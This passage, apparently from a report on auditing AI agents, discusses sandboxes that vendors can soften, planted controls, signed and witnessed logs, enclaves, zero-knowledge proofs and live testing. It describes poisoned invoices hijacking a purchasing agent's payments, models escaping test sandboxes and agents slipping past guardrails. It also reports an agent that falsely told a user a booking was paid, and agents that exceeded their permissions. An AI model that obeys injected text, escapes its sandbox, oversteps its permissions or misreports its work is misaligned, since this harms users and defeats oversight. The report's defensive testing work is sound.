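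### Testing the network from inside and outside

From inside the sandbox, the tester tries to reach addresses that the rules should block, including its own server on the public internet. If that server receives a request, the boundary is open, even if the owner believes it is closed. From outside, the tester tries to connect to the mock mailbox and bank, and watches its own server for unexpected traffic throughout the test. Checks like these could have revealed the open connection in Irregular's tests before a model used it.

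The tester should try every tool the agent has, because trying only the container's command line would miss tools that run outside the container, such as web search in UK AISI's Inspect. The tester should also check that the sandbox doesn't block anything the live agent can reach, such as suppliers' websites.

A network check is valid only until somebody changes the rules, so the tester should repeat it before each batch of runs. The check will also miss unknown flaws. According to SC Media's commentary, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test in July by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in a server that handled software downloads. A tester who had tried a list of forbidden addresses beforehand would probably have found them all blocked.

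### Would the test have revealed a weakness?

Suppose the purchasing agent resists all 150 attacks. If attacks succeed in the sandbox at a rate *q*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *q*)¹⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 2%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate in the sandbox is below about 2%, assuming the attempts are independent and represent the attacks the tester cares about. The calculation doesn't limit the rate in real use, because the tester would also see no successes if a filter had deleted every poisoned invoice before the agent read it, or if the attacks had never been in the test, as was the case for 39 of the 43 attacks in the benchmark Shaw audited.

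Testers can expose such faults with planted controls, which are known weaknesses or attacks placed in a test to check that the test would reveal them. The tester might run the sandbox with an agent instructed to obey any request in an invoice. If a poisoned invoice doesn't make even this agent attempt a payment, the sandbox is probably stopping the attack. If the owner runs the software around the model, the tester needs the owner's help to do this, so the owner will know about the plant. A more discreet plant is a harmless request that the live agent usually carries out, such as copying a reply to a second address at the supplier, in a message that otherwise resembles an attack. If the agent never carries out the request in the sandbox, the message may not be reaching it.

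Suppose a softened sandbox hides each planted weakness with probability 0.3. With ten independent plants, the chance that at least one fails to show up is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

If a single filter hides either all ten plants or none, planting ten is no better than planting one, and the chance is 30%. The tester should therefore vary the wording and routes to make the results more independent.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the owner can't tell plants from other tests. An owner that recognises a plant can let it work and keep hiding the real weaknesses. If the owner recognises half the plants, the chance of catching the sandbox falls to 80%. If it recognises nine in ten, the chance is 26%, and if it recognises them all, the plants are useless.

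*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) makes a similar calculation for fairness audits, in which an auditor checks whether a model treats groups of people alike. The auditor hides *k* "canaries", queries whose answers it can verify, among the *n* queries in the audit. If the provider alters *m* of the answers and the auditor always detects an altered answer to a canary, the chance of catching the provider is about 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ. If the provider alters 20 of 200 answers, 30 canaries give a 96% chance of catching it.

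Plants can also raise false alarms. If an honest sandbox misses 5% of plants because models' behavior varies between runs, it has a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten. Requiring two misses before raising the alarm cuts the chance of a false alarm to 9%, but it also cuts the chance of catching the softened sandbox from 97% to 85%. With only ten plants, investigating each miss is usually better than relying on a threshold.

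### When the owner gives the tester different answers

Most research on this problem concerns fairness audits, but the reasoning carries over to security tests.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, imagine a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was because of their shoes. An online service can lie in the same way. It decides with its real model, constructs a harmless model that reaches the same decision in that one case, and gives the harmless model's reasons. Nobody can expose the lie from a single answer, because a suitable harmless model always exists. But if two people wear the same shoes and only one gets in, the explanation must be false. In an example using German credit data, Le Merrer and Trédan estimated that a user would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs of queries, depending on the hidden feature, to detect the lie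 with 99% confidence. The owner of the purchasing agent could similarly say that the model had recognised a fraud when the message had actually been deleted by a filter that customers don't have.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who can use only an interface that the audited company provides. The company knows the queries and the pass mark, so it can return answers that pass. A fair model could have given the same answers, so the auditor can't detect the manipulation, however many queries they send.

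The paper's solution is to compare the answers with a second source that the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as what ordinary users see. Researchers used this method to find discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. The paper also simulates a model that gave women a favourable answer only 24% as often as men, with an audit interface that altered enough answers to raise that ratio to the required 80%. The paper reports a 70% chance of catching this with 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries. That figure is doubtful because the paper's own formula gives nearly 100% for the same inputs, but either figure is much better than the auditor could achieve with the company's interface alone.

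The second source can be noisy as long as the auditor knows roughly how noisy it is. The auditor must not get that estimate from the company, which could exaggerate the noise enough to hide the manipulation. For the purchasing agent, the tester might take 100 unusual but harmless invoices and compare how often the agent asks for human approval in the sandbox and, with permission, in a customer's account. Some of the difference will come from the customer's own settings. If the vendor got to decide how much, it could attribute any gap to those settings.

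A company that knows what the auditor expects can defeat the comparison. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that such a company can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. They add that current practice requires auditors to notify companies in advance, which gives companies time to prepare. So the tester should keep its plants and comparison data secret, and not reuse them once the owner has seen them. Secrecy also depends on the tester's honesty. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies a company that acts through a colluding auditor, and points out that the earlier work it reviews treats the auditor as trustworthy.

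*API-TAIL* tests whether an owner sends some requests to a different model. Legitimate settings, such as a default system prompt, shift all of a model's answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model. Other tests that allowed for the same settings had no power to detect a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests. But the tester has to work out how likely the advertised model was to write each answer, which normally requires a copy of the model. The experiments used Qwen and Gemma models, which anyone can download. A tester of a secret model would have to rely on the other checks.

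### Keeping records outside the agent's reach

An agent's own account of a run is poor evidence of what happened. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes an agent that clicked the payment button on a flight-booking site and claimed to see a message confirming payment, although the page still showed the payment form. The agent then added the flights to the user's calendar and told the user that the booking was complete.

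Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to collect evidence that an agent cannot alter or anticipate. Before a run, HarnessAudit derives rules from the task description, such as which customer's records the agent may open, and hides them from the agent. During the run, it appends every tool call and message to a log, and it records the state of the environment before and after. It loads the hidden rules and checks the log against them only after the run ends. Because it keeps the evidence, another tester can grade the run again without rerunning the agent.

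Liu and colleagues used HarnessAudit on 210 tasks with ten combinations of model and harness, and found that agents often completed tasks while breaking rules. In the OpenClaw harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks but only 0.34 for staying within its permissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. A tester who looked only at task completion would have preferred the wrong model for handling payments. Comparing the mock bank's ledger before and after each run would reveal a theft that the purchasing agent didn't mention.

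HarnessAudit protects the record from the agent but not from whoever runs the machine. Its program only adds to the log, but an administrator could still edit the file. For products such as Claude Code and Codex, HarnessAudit builds the log from session files that the product writes, so an owner who controlled those files could change them first. The tester can reduce this risk by keeping its own record of everything it sent and received, and by copying the owner's logs as soon as each run ends. A witnessed log, whose fingerprint an outside party holds, would also expose later changes.

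### Repeating the test without notice

A tester can also do back-checks like those in Gujarat in the sandbox itself, by returning unannounced and repeating a random selection of the earlier attacks. This can detect a filter that the owner tightened only for the test, as well as honest updates that have made the first result out of date. It can't detect a sandbox that is always too easy, because the second result will match the first.

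A handful of repeats is too few. If the true rate had risen to 10%, ten attacks would still all fail 35% of the time. To compare two rates *q* and *r*, the tester needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*q*(1 − *q*) + *r*(1 − *r*)] / (*q* − *r*)²

attempts in each round. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 10%, the formula gives about 135, and a slightly more accurate version gives about 140. The same calculation applies to a comparison of two environments, so telling the purchasing agent's sandbox from real use would take about 280 attempts in all. Telling 2% from 5% would take about 590 in each.

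These figures assume independent attempts and the same mix of attacks on both sides. Sending 140 slightly reworded copies of one email may provide little more information than a single attempt, because they may all succeed or fail together. The tester should do this calculation, called a power analysis, before agreeing on a price and a deadline, because most comparisons are pointless if the owner allows only 30 attempts.

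### Running the same test in two environments

If the tester can build even a rough environment of its own, it can run the same attacks there and in the owner's sandbox. Baek and colleagues describe an exercise that gives some idea of how much two environments can differ when both are built honestly. In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three models on the same 12 scenarios, running each scenario ten times per model in each institute's environment. They measured whether agents leaked data during routine work, such as welcoming new employees or handling refunds, with no attacker present.

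The institutes agreed on the main features of the agent software and on the marking criteria, but each built its own environment. Singapore's tools were mock or locally installed, while some of Korea's were live services. In Singapore's version, the simulated user talked directly to the agent, but in Korea's, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question.

The biggest gap was for a model the institutes call Model B. On the six scenarios Singapore had designed, it finished 35 of 60 runs fully correctly and safely in Singapore's environment, but only 21 of 60 in Korea's. For the other five combinations of model and scenario set, the two environments differed by less than five percentage points. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Model B's between 1% and 2% of the time. But this was the largest of six gaps, and repeated runs of one scenario tend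 to have similar results, so the probability of seeing a gap this large by chance may be higher. The ranking also changed, with Model B leading on the main measures in Singapore's environment but Model A carrying out the Korean scenarios more correctly in Korea's.

The environments also differed in how many checks applied. If an agent never sent an email, the institutes marked the check for passwords in that email as not applicable, because otherwise an agent that failed early could have looked safe. For Model A on Singapore's scenarios, 6 of 290 checks were not applicable in Singapore's environment and 37 of 290 in Korea's.

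Testing in a second environment can't reveal mistakes in the parts that the two environments share. The institutes used the same scenarios and criteria, and the same model to mark the runs. In one run, some issue reports contained sensitive data, but the agent read only their titles. The marking model gave it credit for protecting the data, but a human reviewer judged that the run had never tested this. In the sample that people checked, however, they agreed with the marking model on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for Korea's.

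Suppose the purchasing agent falls for 3 of 150 attacks in the owner's sandbox and 15 of 150 in the tester's environment. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but the vendor could fairly reply that the tester's environment is the unrealistic one. The tester can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. It might copy the sandbox's filter settings into its own environment and repeat the attacks, then restore the old settings, disconnect a mail connector and repeat them again. If the rate falls to 2% only with the sandbox's filter, the remaining question is which filter customers get.

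Similar results in the owner's sandbox and the tester's own version would be reassuring only if the tester had sources other than the owner. If the owner left a connector out of both the sandbox and its documentation, a version built from that documentation would lack the connector too.

### What to put in the contract

Some faults will be found only after the tester has signed its findings. SC Media's commentary proposes contract terms to cover these faults, mainly for customers of outside testing firms. When the owner runs the sandbox, the tester needs similar promises from the owner, and the customer needs them from both.

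The commentary recommends a dated record of every run, giving

- the version of the environment or harness;
- the network rules actually in force;
- the systems the agent was allowed to target;
- the model and its safeguard settings;
- whether other customers shared the environment;
- where to find the surviving evidence.

The tester should receive its copy of the record when the run ends, because months later the owner may have deleted the logs needed to reconstruct it. The contract should also require the owner to keep those logs for as long as customers are likely to rely on the result.

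The owner should also have to tell the tester about changes. If the vendor of the purchasing agent replaces the model or adds a connector in the month after the test, the tester needs to know so that it can decide which attacks to repeat. SC Media's commentary says customers should also be told about material defects, though not every minor bug, in any environment or shared service their runs used, even if someone discovered the defect during another customer's test.

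Finally, the customer should have the right to ask whether a newly discovered fault affected its test. Suppose the vendor learns in November that its sandbox had lacked a mail connector since April. A customer who bought the agent based on a June test could ask which of that test's 150 runs used the faulty version. If the vendor had kept a proper record of each run, it could answer in an afternoon, and the tester could repeat the affected attacks with the connector restored.

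## Can attestation and signed logs replace trust in the owner?

A fingerprint of the purchasing agent's mail filter proves little if the vendor's own machine reports it. With remote attestation, the processor itself fingerprints the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the machine's operator should be unable to reach. The tester no longer has to trust the vendor about which software ran, but does have to trust the company that made the chip.

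### How the hardware identifies the software

The software runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even an administrator with full control of the operating system can't read it. For the purchasing agent, an attested test could go like this:

1. The vendor and the tester agree on a package containing the agent's software, the mail filter and its settings, the mock mailbox, the mock bank and the program that writes the log. The tester computes the package's fingerprint, which becomes the approved value.
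2. The vendor starts the package in an enclave. The processor hashes the software as it loads, which gives the *measurement*, *m*.
3. The tester sends a random number that nobody has used before, called a nonce.
4. The hardware returns a signed statement, *A* = Sign(*m* ‖ nonce ‖ time), where ‖ means that it joins the items together before signing them.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the recipient of an attestation statement. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must equal the approved value, and the nonce must be fresh. Without the nonce, the vendor could resend a genuine statement from last month. If someone has tightened the filter since the agreement, the measurement will differ and the second check will fail.

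The second check is reliable only if the approved value is. Bicakci writes about a public agency that uses AI to help judge grant applications. He sees a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the list of approved values, and would prefer an independent keeper. A vendor that kept the list for its own sandbox could approve the stricter filter just before the test, so the tester should hold the list, or the vendor should publish it with a date the vendor can't change.

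The measurement also describes the software only as it was at launch. If the filter downloads its rules afterwards, the vendor can change them without changing the measurement, unless the package also fingerprints the download. The tester therefore needs to know what the measurement covers.

An enclave can also keep the tester's attacks secret. It creates a pair of encryption keys at launch and includes the public key in its signed statement. The tester encrypts the attacks with that key, and only the enclave can decrypt them, so the owner can't pick out the planted controls. But the attacks don't stay secret if the agent sends each email to a model on the vendor's ordinary servers, where the vendor can read it.

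### What an outside witness adds to a log

A hash-linked log makes each entry's fingerprint depend on all the entries before it. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, use the rule

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ),

where H is the hash function, *m*ᵢ is the fingerprint of entry *i* alone, and *c*ᵢ is the running fingerprint of the whole log up to that point. Suppose the purchasing agent's test produces 600 entries and the vendor later changes entry 40, which records a payment to a thief. Every running fingerprint from *c*₄₀ to *c*₆₀₀ then changes.

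The vendor could recompute all the fingerprints, since anyone can produce a consistent final fingerprint for a forged log, as Duddu and colleagues note. The vendor's own signature would not help much, because, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) puts it, a signed receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion. The log therefore needs a witness, such as the tester or a public register, that receives the final fingerprint, *c*₆₀₀, when the test ends. The vendor then can't produce a different log that matches it.

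The witness doesn't have to read the log, which matters when it contains customers' bank details. If entry 40 is disputed, the vendor can reveal that entry, the running fingerprint before it and the individual fingerprints of the later entries, but not their contents. The tester can then recompute *c*₆₀₀ and check whether it matches the value the witness received. The vendor should add random text to each entry before fingerprinting it, so that nobody can guess a short entry from its fingerprint.

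The vendor can change any result until the witness has its fingerprint. A vendor that deposits a fingerprint only at the end of each day could change the morning's results before then, so it should deposit one after every run. Bicakci also recommends a timestamp from a trusted service and a public log that only allows additions.

A witnessed log can't reveal an entry that was false when it was written. If the logging program writes "payment refused" when the mock bank has paid, the witness will hold the fingerprint of a false record, and every later check will pass. An enclave helps because the logging program is part of the package the tester approved, so a dishonest substitute would change the measurement. KNOX combines the two methods by having the hardware sign the log's final fingerprint, which takes about 4 milliseconds. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system for Arm processors that similarly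 ties an agent's log to the enclave's signed statement and to the rules the agent ran under.

Runs can still disappear, because KNOX discards the record of the run in progress after a crash or a shutdown by the machine's operator. The vendor can't see inside the enclave, but if the mock bank runs on an ordinary server, the vendor can see a payment request arrive and shut down the enclave's machine. If 15 attacks would have succeeded, the vendor needs to discard only 12 runs to reduce the count to 3, so the tester should number the 150 runs in advance and investigate every missing result.

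### Attestable audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a complete evaluation around enclaves, for cases where the company won't give the auditor its model and the auditor won't show the company its questions.

The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions. An enclave then starts from a public software image and publishes a signed statement containing its encryption key. After checking the statement, the company encrypts and uploads its model, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in an inner sandbox, so that faulty or malicious code in the test or the model can't interfere with the process. It outputs only an overall score, which it posts in a public log with a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The enclave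 doesn't reveal the model or the questions to anyone.

The same design lets a customer check that the company is serving the model the auditor tested. The company loads its model into another enclave, which retrieves the published statement, hashes the model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. The customer sends this enclave an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a new signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A customer who gets a dangerous answer can use this statement to show a regulator that it came from a model that passed the audit.

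The researchers built a prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model. They compressed the model's numbers to 4 bits each to fit it into memory, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs such models.

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, uncompressed model |
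|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Speed in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave did not cause the lower accuracy. The compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs on ordinary processors without an enclave, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compression and a difference in how much text the model could process at once.

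At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. Switching from the GPU to an ordinary processor is the larger factor, and adding the enclave then roughly doubles the cost.

For a single test, even a 48-fold difference in cost may not matter. If each of the purchasing agent's 150 runs used 2,000 tokens, the test would cost about $17 in the enclave and 36 cents on the GPU, both negligible compared with a $10 million contract. The slowdown is a bigger problem, because the test would take 45 hours instead of 25 minutes, although the tester could divide it among several machines. The prototype also asked fixed questions of a single model, with no mailbox, no payment tool and no attacker adjusting each email after the last one failed.

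### Faster enclaves and enclaves for agents

Schnabl and colleagues left GPU enclaves, which have since become much more practical, to future work. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on up to eight of Nvidia's B200 chips with the protection on and off, changing nothing else. The protection reduced the amount of text the machine could process by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but the reduction could be 30% to 40% with standard software. The largest model they report on had 397 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the one in the Cambridge prototype. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only performance and assumed that the protection works.

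KNOX applies enclaves to agents that use tools. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and writes down which tools the agent should call, in what order and with what details. A second model does the work, and a monitor blocks any tool call that departs from the plan. The models, the monitor and the log are all inside enclaves. The checks and signatures added less than 1% to the running time. Duddu and colleagues estimate from earlier benchmarks that the enclaves themselves add less than 7%.

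In the experiments, the monitor blocked every departure from the plan, as expected from a rule that allows only exact matches. It did less well when it relied on another model to judge whether sending someone's data was legal. With one of the three models that performed the tasks, it missed 18% of the violations.

KNOX would be a poor fit for the purchasing agent, because the planner would have to know the amount of each payment before the agent had read the invoice. Like a stricter filter, KNOX would also make the agent look safer than it is if customers didn't get the same monitor. But the log records blocked attempts, so the tester could count them.

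The experiments also show that a test can be secure but unrealistic. Duddu and colleagues turned the 333 tools of a prompt-injection benchmark into functions that return placeholder responses. An enclave can provide a reliable record of an agent using a fake Gmail, but the record won't show how the agent would treat a real inbox. The hardware's attestation also doesn't directly show whether KNOX installed the restrictions it derives for each request. Duddu and colleagues suggest a way to show this but have not yet built it.

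### Proving that a guardrail ran

Enclaves can also provide evidence about an agent in everyday use. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who advertises a safety filter but may not run it. The paper's solution is to put the filter in a public program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The enclave measures this program, and the developer then loads the private agent into it. When a user asks for proof, the enclave signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply. The user can check the signature without seeing the agent's code or instructions.

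The team built this for OpenClaw agents and tested whether the checks would catch tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, altered the signed statement 100 times and changed the agent's reply 100 times, and the checks caught every change. Running in the enclave made the filter and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and producing a signed statement took about another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one that could run the agent without an enclave, but that is $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01, or about $138 a month if it runs continuously.

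Signed statements from the live purchasing agent would settle one of the biggest doubts about the sandbox, because a customer could use them to check that the agent's mail filter was the one in the test.

Jin and colleagues warn that the proof doesn't show that an agent is safe. One of their filters, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. A malicious developer can study the public filter and train or instruct the agent to get around it. The enclave also doesn't measure the private agent, so an agent that found a flaw in the surrounding program might bypass the filter altogether. They suggest letting the developer supply only text instructions, not code.

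The proof also covers only what runs inside the enclave. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service, and so did the filter's own model, Llama Guard 3. The signed statement therefore showed that the program had requested a verdict from the service, but not which model had produced it. Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust such services.

### Proofs that don't depend on special hardware

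A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. An owner could publish a fingerprint of a secret model and later use such a proof to show that this model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. The tester would not have to trust the owner or any chipmaker.

Producing these proofs takes a lot of computing. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so proving a 100-token email would take three days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one full calculation by a model of that size, and that a client could check the proof in 2.4 seconds. That paper's own protocol is far faster, but each of its proofs contains some of the model's weights,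 which the owner wants to keep secret.

Proving times are falling quickly. *FlashProve-Next* describes FlashProve as the most efficient full system, with a proving time per GPU about 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary eight-GPU server takes to process the same prompt. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a 32-billion-parameter model, which is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, though part of the improvement comes from a better GPU. If that rate held for an agent's longer conversations, proving the 300,000 tokens of the purchasing agent's test would take between one and two hours. Sable does not yet hide the model, so a vendor with a secret model couldn't use it.

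Proofs may therefore be practical for a single test even if they are impractical for every customer's request. But nobody seems to sell them yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and rates the method as still needing research and development.

*FlashProve-Next* points out that the full zero-knowledge systems prove a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, which is not exactly the version that runs. A proof about the model's answers also doesn't cover the rest of the sandbox. The table shows which changes each method would reveal in the purchasing agent's test.

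| What the vendor does | Attested sandbox | Witnessed log alone | Zero-knowledge proof of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the model after the agreement | Revealed if the model runs in the enclave | Hidden | Revealed |
| Tightens the mail filter after the agreement | Revealed if the measurement covers the settings | Hidden | Hidden |
| Edits the log a week later | Revealed if the hardware signed the log's fingerprint | Revealed | Hidden |
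| Uses a logging program that writes false entries | Revealed if the tester approved an honest program | Hidden | Hidden |
| Leaves a mail connector out of the agreed sandbox | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

### Trusting the chip and the building it is in

Attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. An owner who gets such a key can sign any measurement while running other software on an unprotected machine, and the tester's three checks will all pass.

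*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker must attach a small, cheap device to the machine's memory and take over its operating system. SC Media reports that the attack can expose the signing keys, and that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

These requirements would stop most criminals, but an owner testing its agent on its own premises already has the machine and runs its operating system. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers built enclaves to resist attacks by software, which is why chipmakers and cloud companies offer them jointly. KNOX also excludes physical attacks from its guarantees. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a closely guarded data centre resists physical attacks better. The tester should therefore ask for the sandbox to run at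 a cloud company that neither the vendor nor the tester controls. The cloud company should confirm that the machine is there, because an ordinary signed statement identifies the chip but not whose building it is in.

A guarded building doesn't protect against every weakness. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Other attacks infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use, and a vendor might use them to learn what the tester is trying. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that linking enclaves on processors and GPUs also gives attackers more places to look for weaknesses.

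Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. If each of two enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken, and the tester accepts a result only when both agree, the chance that an owner can forge it falls from 5% to 0.25%. But both enclaves hold the model and the attacks, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises to almost 10%. Using both makes sense when the tester's main concern is forgery, though a vendor who mainly fears theft may refuse.

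Attestation and signed logs are still an improvement on taking the owner's word. Forging a statement takes skill and deliberate effort, so an honest vendor who forgot a setting won't do it by accident. Attestation works best against ordinary carelessness, such as deploying the wrong version of the filter.

### When the agreed sandbox is the wrong one

Attestation can show that the agreed sandbox ran, but not that it resembles real use. If the sandbox lacks one of the live agent's mail connectors and neither the vendor nor the tester notices, every signature will still be valid, but the customer will receive an attack success rate that is wrong for the live agent. Seeing valid signatures may also make the customer less likely to ask whether the sandbox matches real use.

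The tester could detect the missing connector by having the live agent attested as well, but the vendor would have to provide separate fingerprints for the model, its instructions, the filter and each connector. A single fingerprint of everything would never match, because the live agent uses a real bank and the sandbox uses a mock one. With separate fingerprints, the tester could compare only the parts that should be identical.

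Attestation works only for parts that the vendor can put in an enclave. The agent also deals with banks, mail providers and suppliers' websites, which have no reason to provide attestation to an unknown tester. An agent that connects to an unattested tool server can't easily tell whether it has reached the right software. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, reports that such servers are trivially easy to impersonate in one benchmark, and describes Omega, a system that checks a server's attestation before the agent uses it. The tester could demand this check for the mock bank. For a real outside service, the best check is usually its security certificate, which shows who answered but not what software produced the answer or whether it will behave the same way tomorrow.

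Customers also change settings after installation. One may raise the payment limit from $100 to $50,000, and another may forward mail from an old account that nobody filters. If these settings are outside the measured package, the live agent's signed statement will look the same at both companies, and the tester will have to inspect the live systems to find the changes.

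## Would testing in production or inside the company solve the problem?

A sandbox built in advance cannot include the settings that customers change after installation. A tester could avoid this problem by attacking the agent in production, or by working inside the vendor and examining the real systems. European banks already have to accept attacks on their live systems, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting testers inside their companies.

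### Live tests in banking and card payments

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by regulators to undergo threat-led penetration tests. In these tests, hired attackers study and imitate the criminals who could plausibly target the firm. Under Article 26, the tests must run on live production systems that support the firm's critical or important functions, normally at least once every three years.

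DORA limits several of the ways a tested party can make a test easier. The firm proposes which functions to include, but a regulator must approve them. Under detailed rules from 2025, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and only a small control team inside the firm knows about it. The firm could still tighten its defences, but the control team would have to arrange this without telling the staff who operate them about the test. The firm also hires and pays the outside testers, so they still have an incentive to please it.

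A live test can do damage, so the law requires firms to control the risks to data, assets and services, including other companies' services, and lets the head of the control team suspend the test. If attacking a shared supplier such as a cloud company could hurt its other customers, the supplier can arrange a joint test for several financial firms.

The payment-card industry allows testing on a copy of the live system instead. Its data security standard requires companies to separate test environments from live ones and generally to keep real card numbers out of the test environments. Its penetration-testing guidance warns that attacks on a live system can interrupt business, and permits tests on an identical environment if the tester checks that the copy has the same controls. The company must then fix any exploitable flaws in the live system, and the tester repeats the attacks. A customer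 could likewise ask the purchasing agent's vendor to have the tester verify that the sandbox matches the live system.

Neither DORA nor the card rules deal specifically with AI agents, but a bank whose payments depended on one might have to include it in a DORA test.

### What a live test adds and what it risks

Testing in production removes most of the differences that make sandbox results unreliable, because the live purchasing agent has all its connectors, the customer's own payment limits and years of real mail. The vendor could still tighten the live filter during the test, but that might also block invoices that customers want the agent to handle. If the vendor agrees in advance to occasional tests, the tester can work through an ordinary customer's account without telling the vendor which customer or when. The evidence is also better, because the customer's bank records a payment even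 if the vendor's log doesn't.

But the money, the suppliers and their staff are also real. Suppose each attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting somebody who never agreed to take part, perhaps because the agent forwards the poisoned message to a supplier. The chance of at least one such accident is about 10% over 100 attacks and nearly 100% over 15,000.

A live test can be small if it only has to check the result of a longer sandbox test. Suppose attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the sandbox, and the tester wants to know only whether the live rate is much higher. The tester could stop after 100 attacks or six hijacked payments, whichever comes first. Six hijacked payments would be enough to show that the sandbox was misleading, because the chance of reaching six is only about 1.5% if the live rate is also 2%. If the live rate is 10%, the chance is 94%, and the test will typically end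 after about 60 attacks.

The tester and the customer still have to keep those six payments from hurting anyone. They could have the attacks direct the money to a test account that the tester controls, so the tester can return it. A participating supplier that the agent has paid before is more useful than an invented one, because the agent may treat an unknown supplier more cautiously.

The bank should enforce the test's spending limit, because lowering the agent's own limit would make some attacks fail for a reason that won't protect the customer after the test. The bank could block any payment above $50 to the test account while the agent's limit stayed the same. The tester would count a blocked payment as a successful attack, and the six hijacks would put at most $300 at risk.

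The test should also stop immediately if a payment or message goes to anyone who hasn't agreed to receive it. Someone at the customer needs to be able to switch the agent off without first asking the tester or the vendor. Afterwards, the tester should remove the poisoned mail and clear any trace of it from the agent's memory.

The incidents at Irregular showed that misuse tests with the guardrails off are too dangerous to run on a live system. An attack designed to delete a customer's accounts should also stay in a sandbox. Even a well-run live test covers only one customer's settings, so it may provide little evidence about another customer with a higher payment limit.

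### Moving the tester into the company

Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessments, in which the tester works inside the company, to existing on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production. A tester at the vendor's office could compare the sandbox's filter settings with the live ones in minutes, then ask the engineers why one system has six mail connectors and the other has five. Following up on a surprise is also easier because the tester doesn't have to negotiate new access every time.

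The pilots so far have covered AI companies' internal agents, which write code and run experiments, rather than products sold to customers. In the first pilot, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses for its internal agents (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions.

Rein found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published its account in March. None of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to METR, Anthropic received the full 26 pages of findings, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published its overall judgement but little of the evidence for it.

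### Two separate exercises at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out two exercises at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The exercises overlapped in time but had different subjects and terms.

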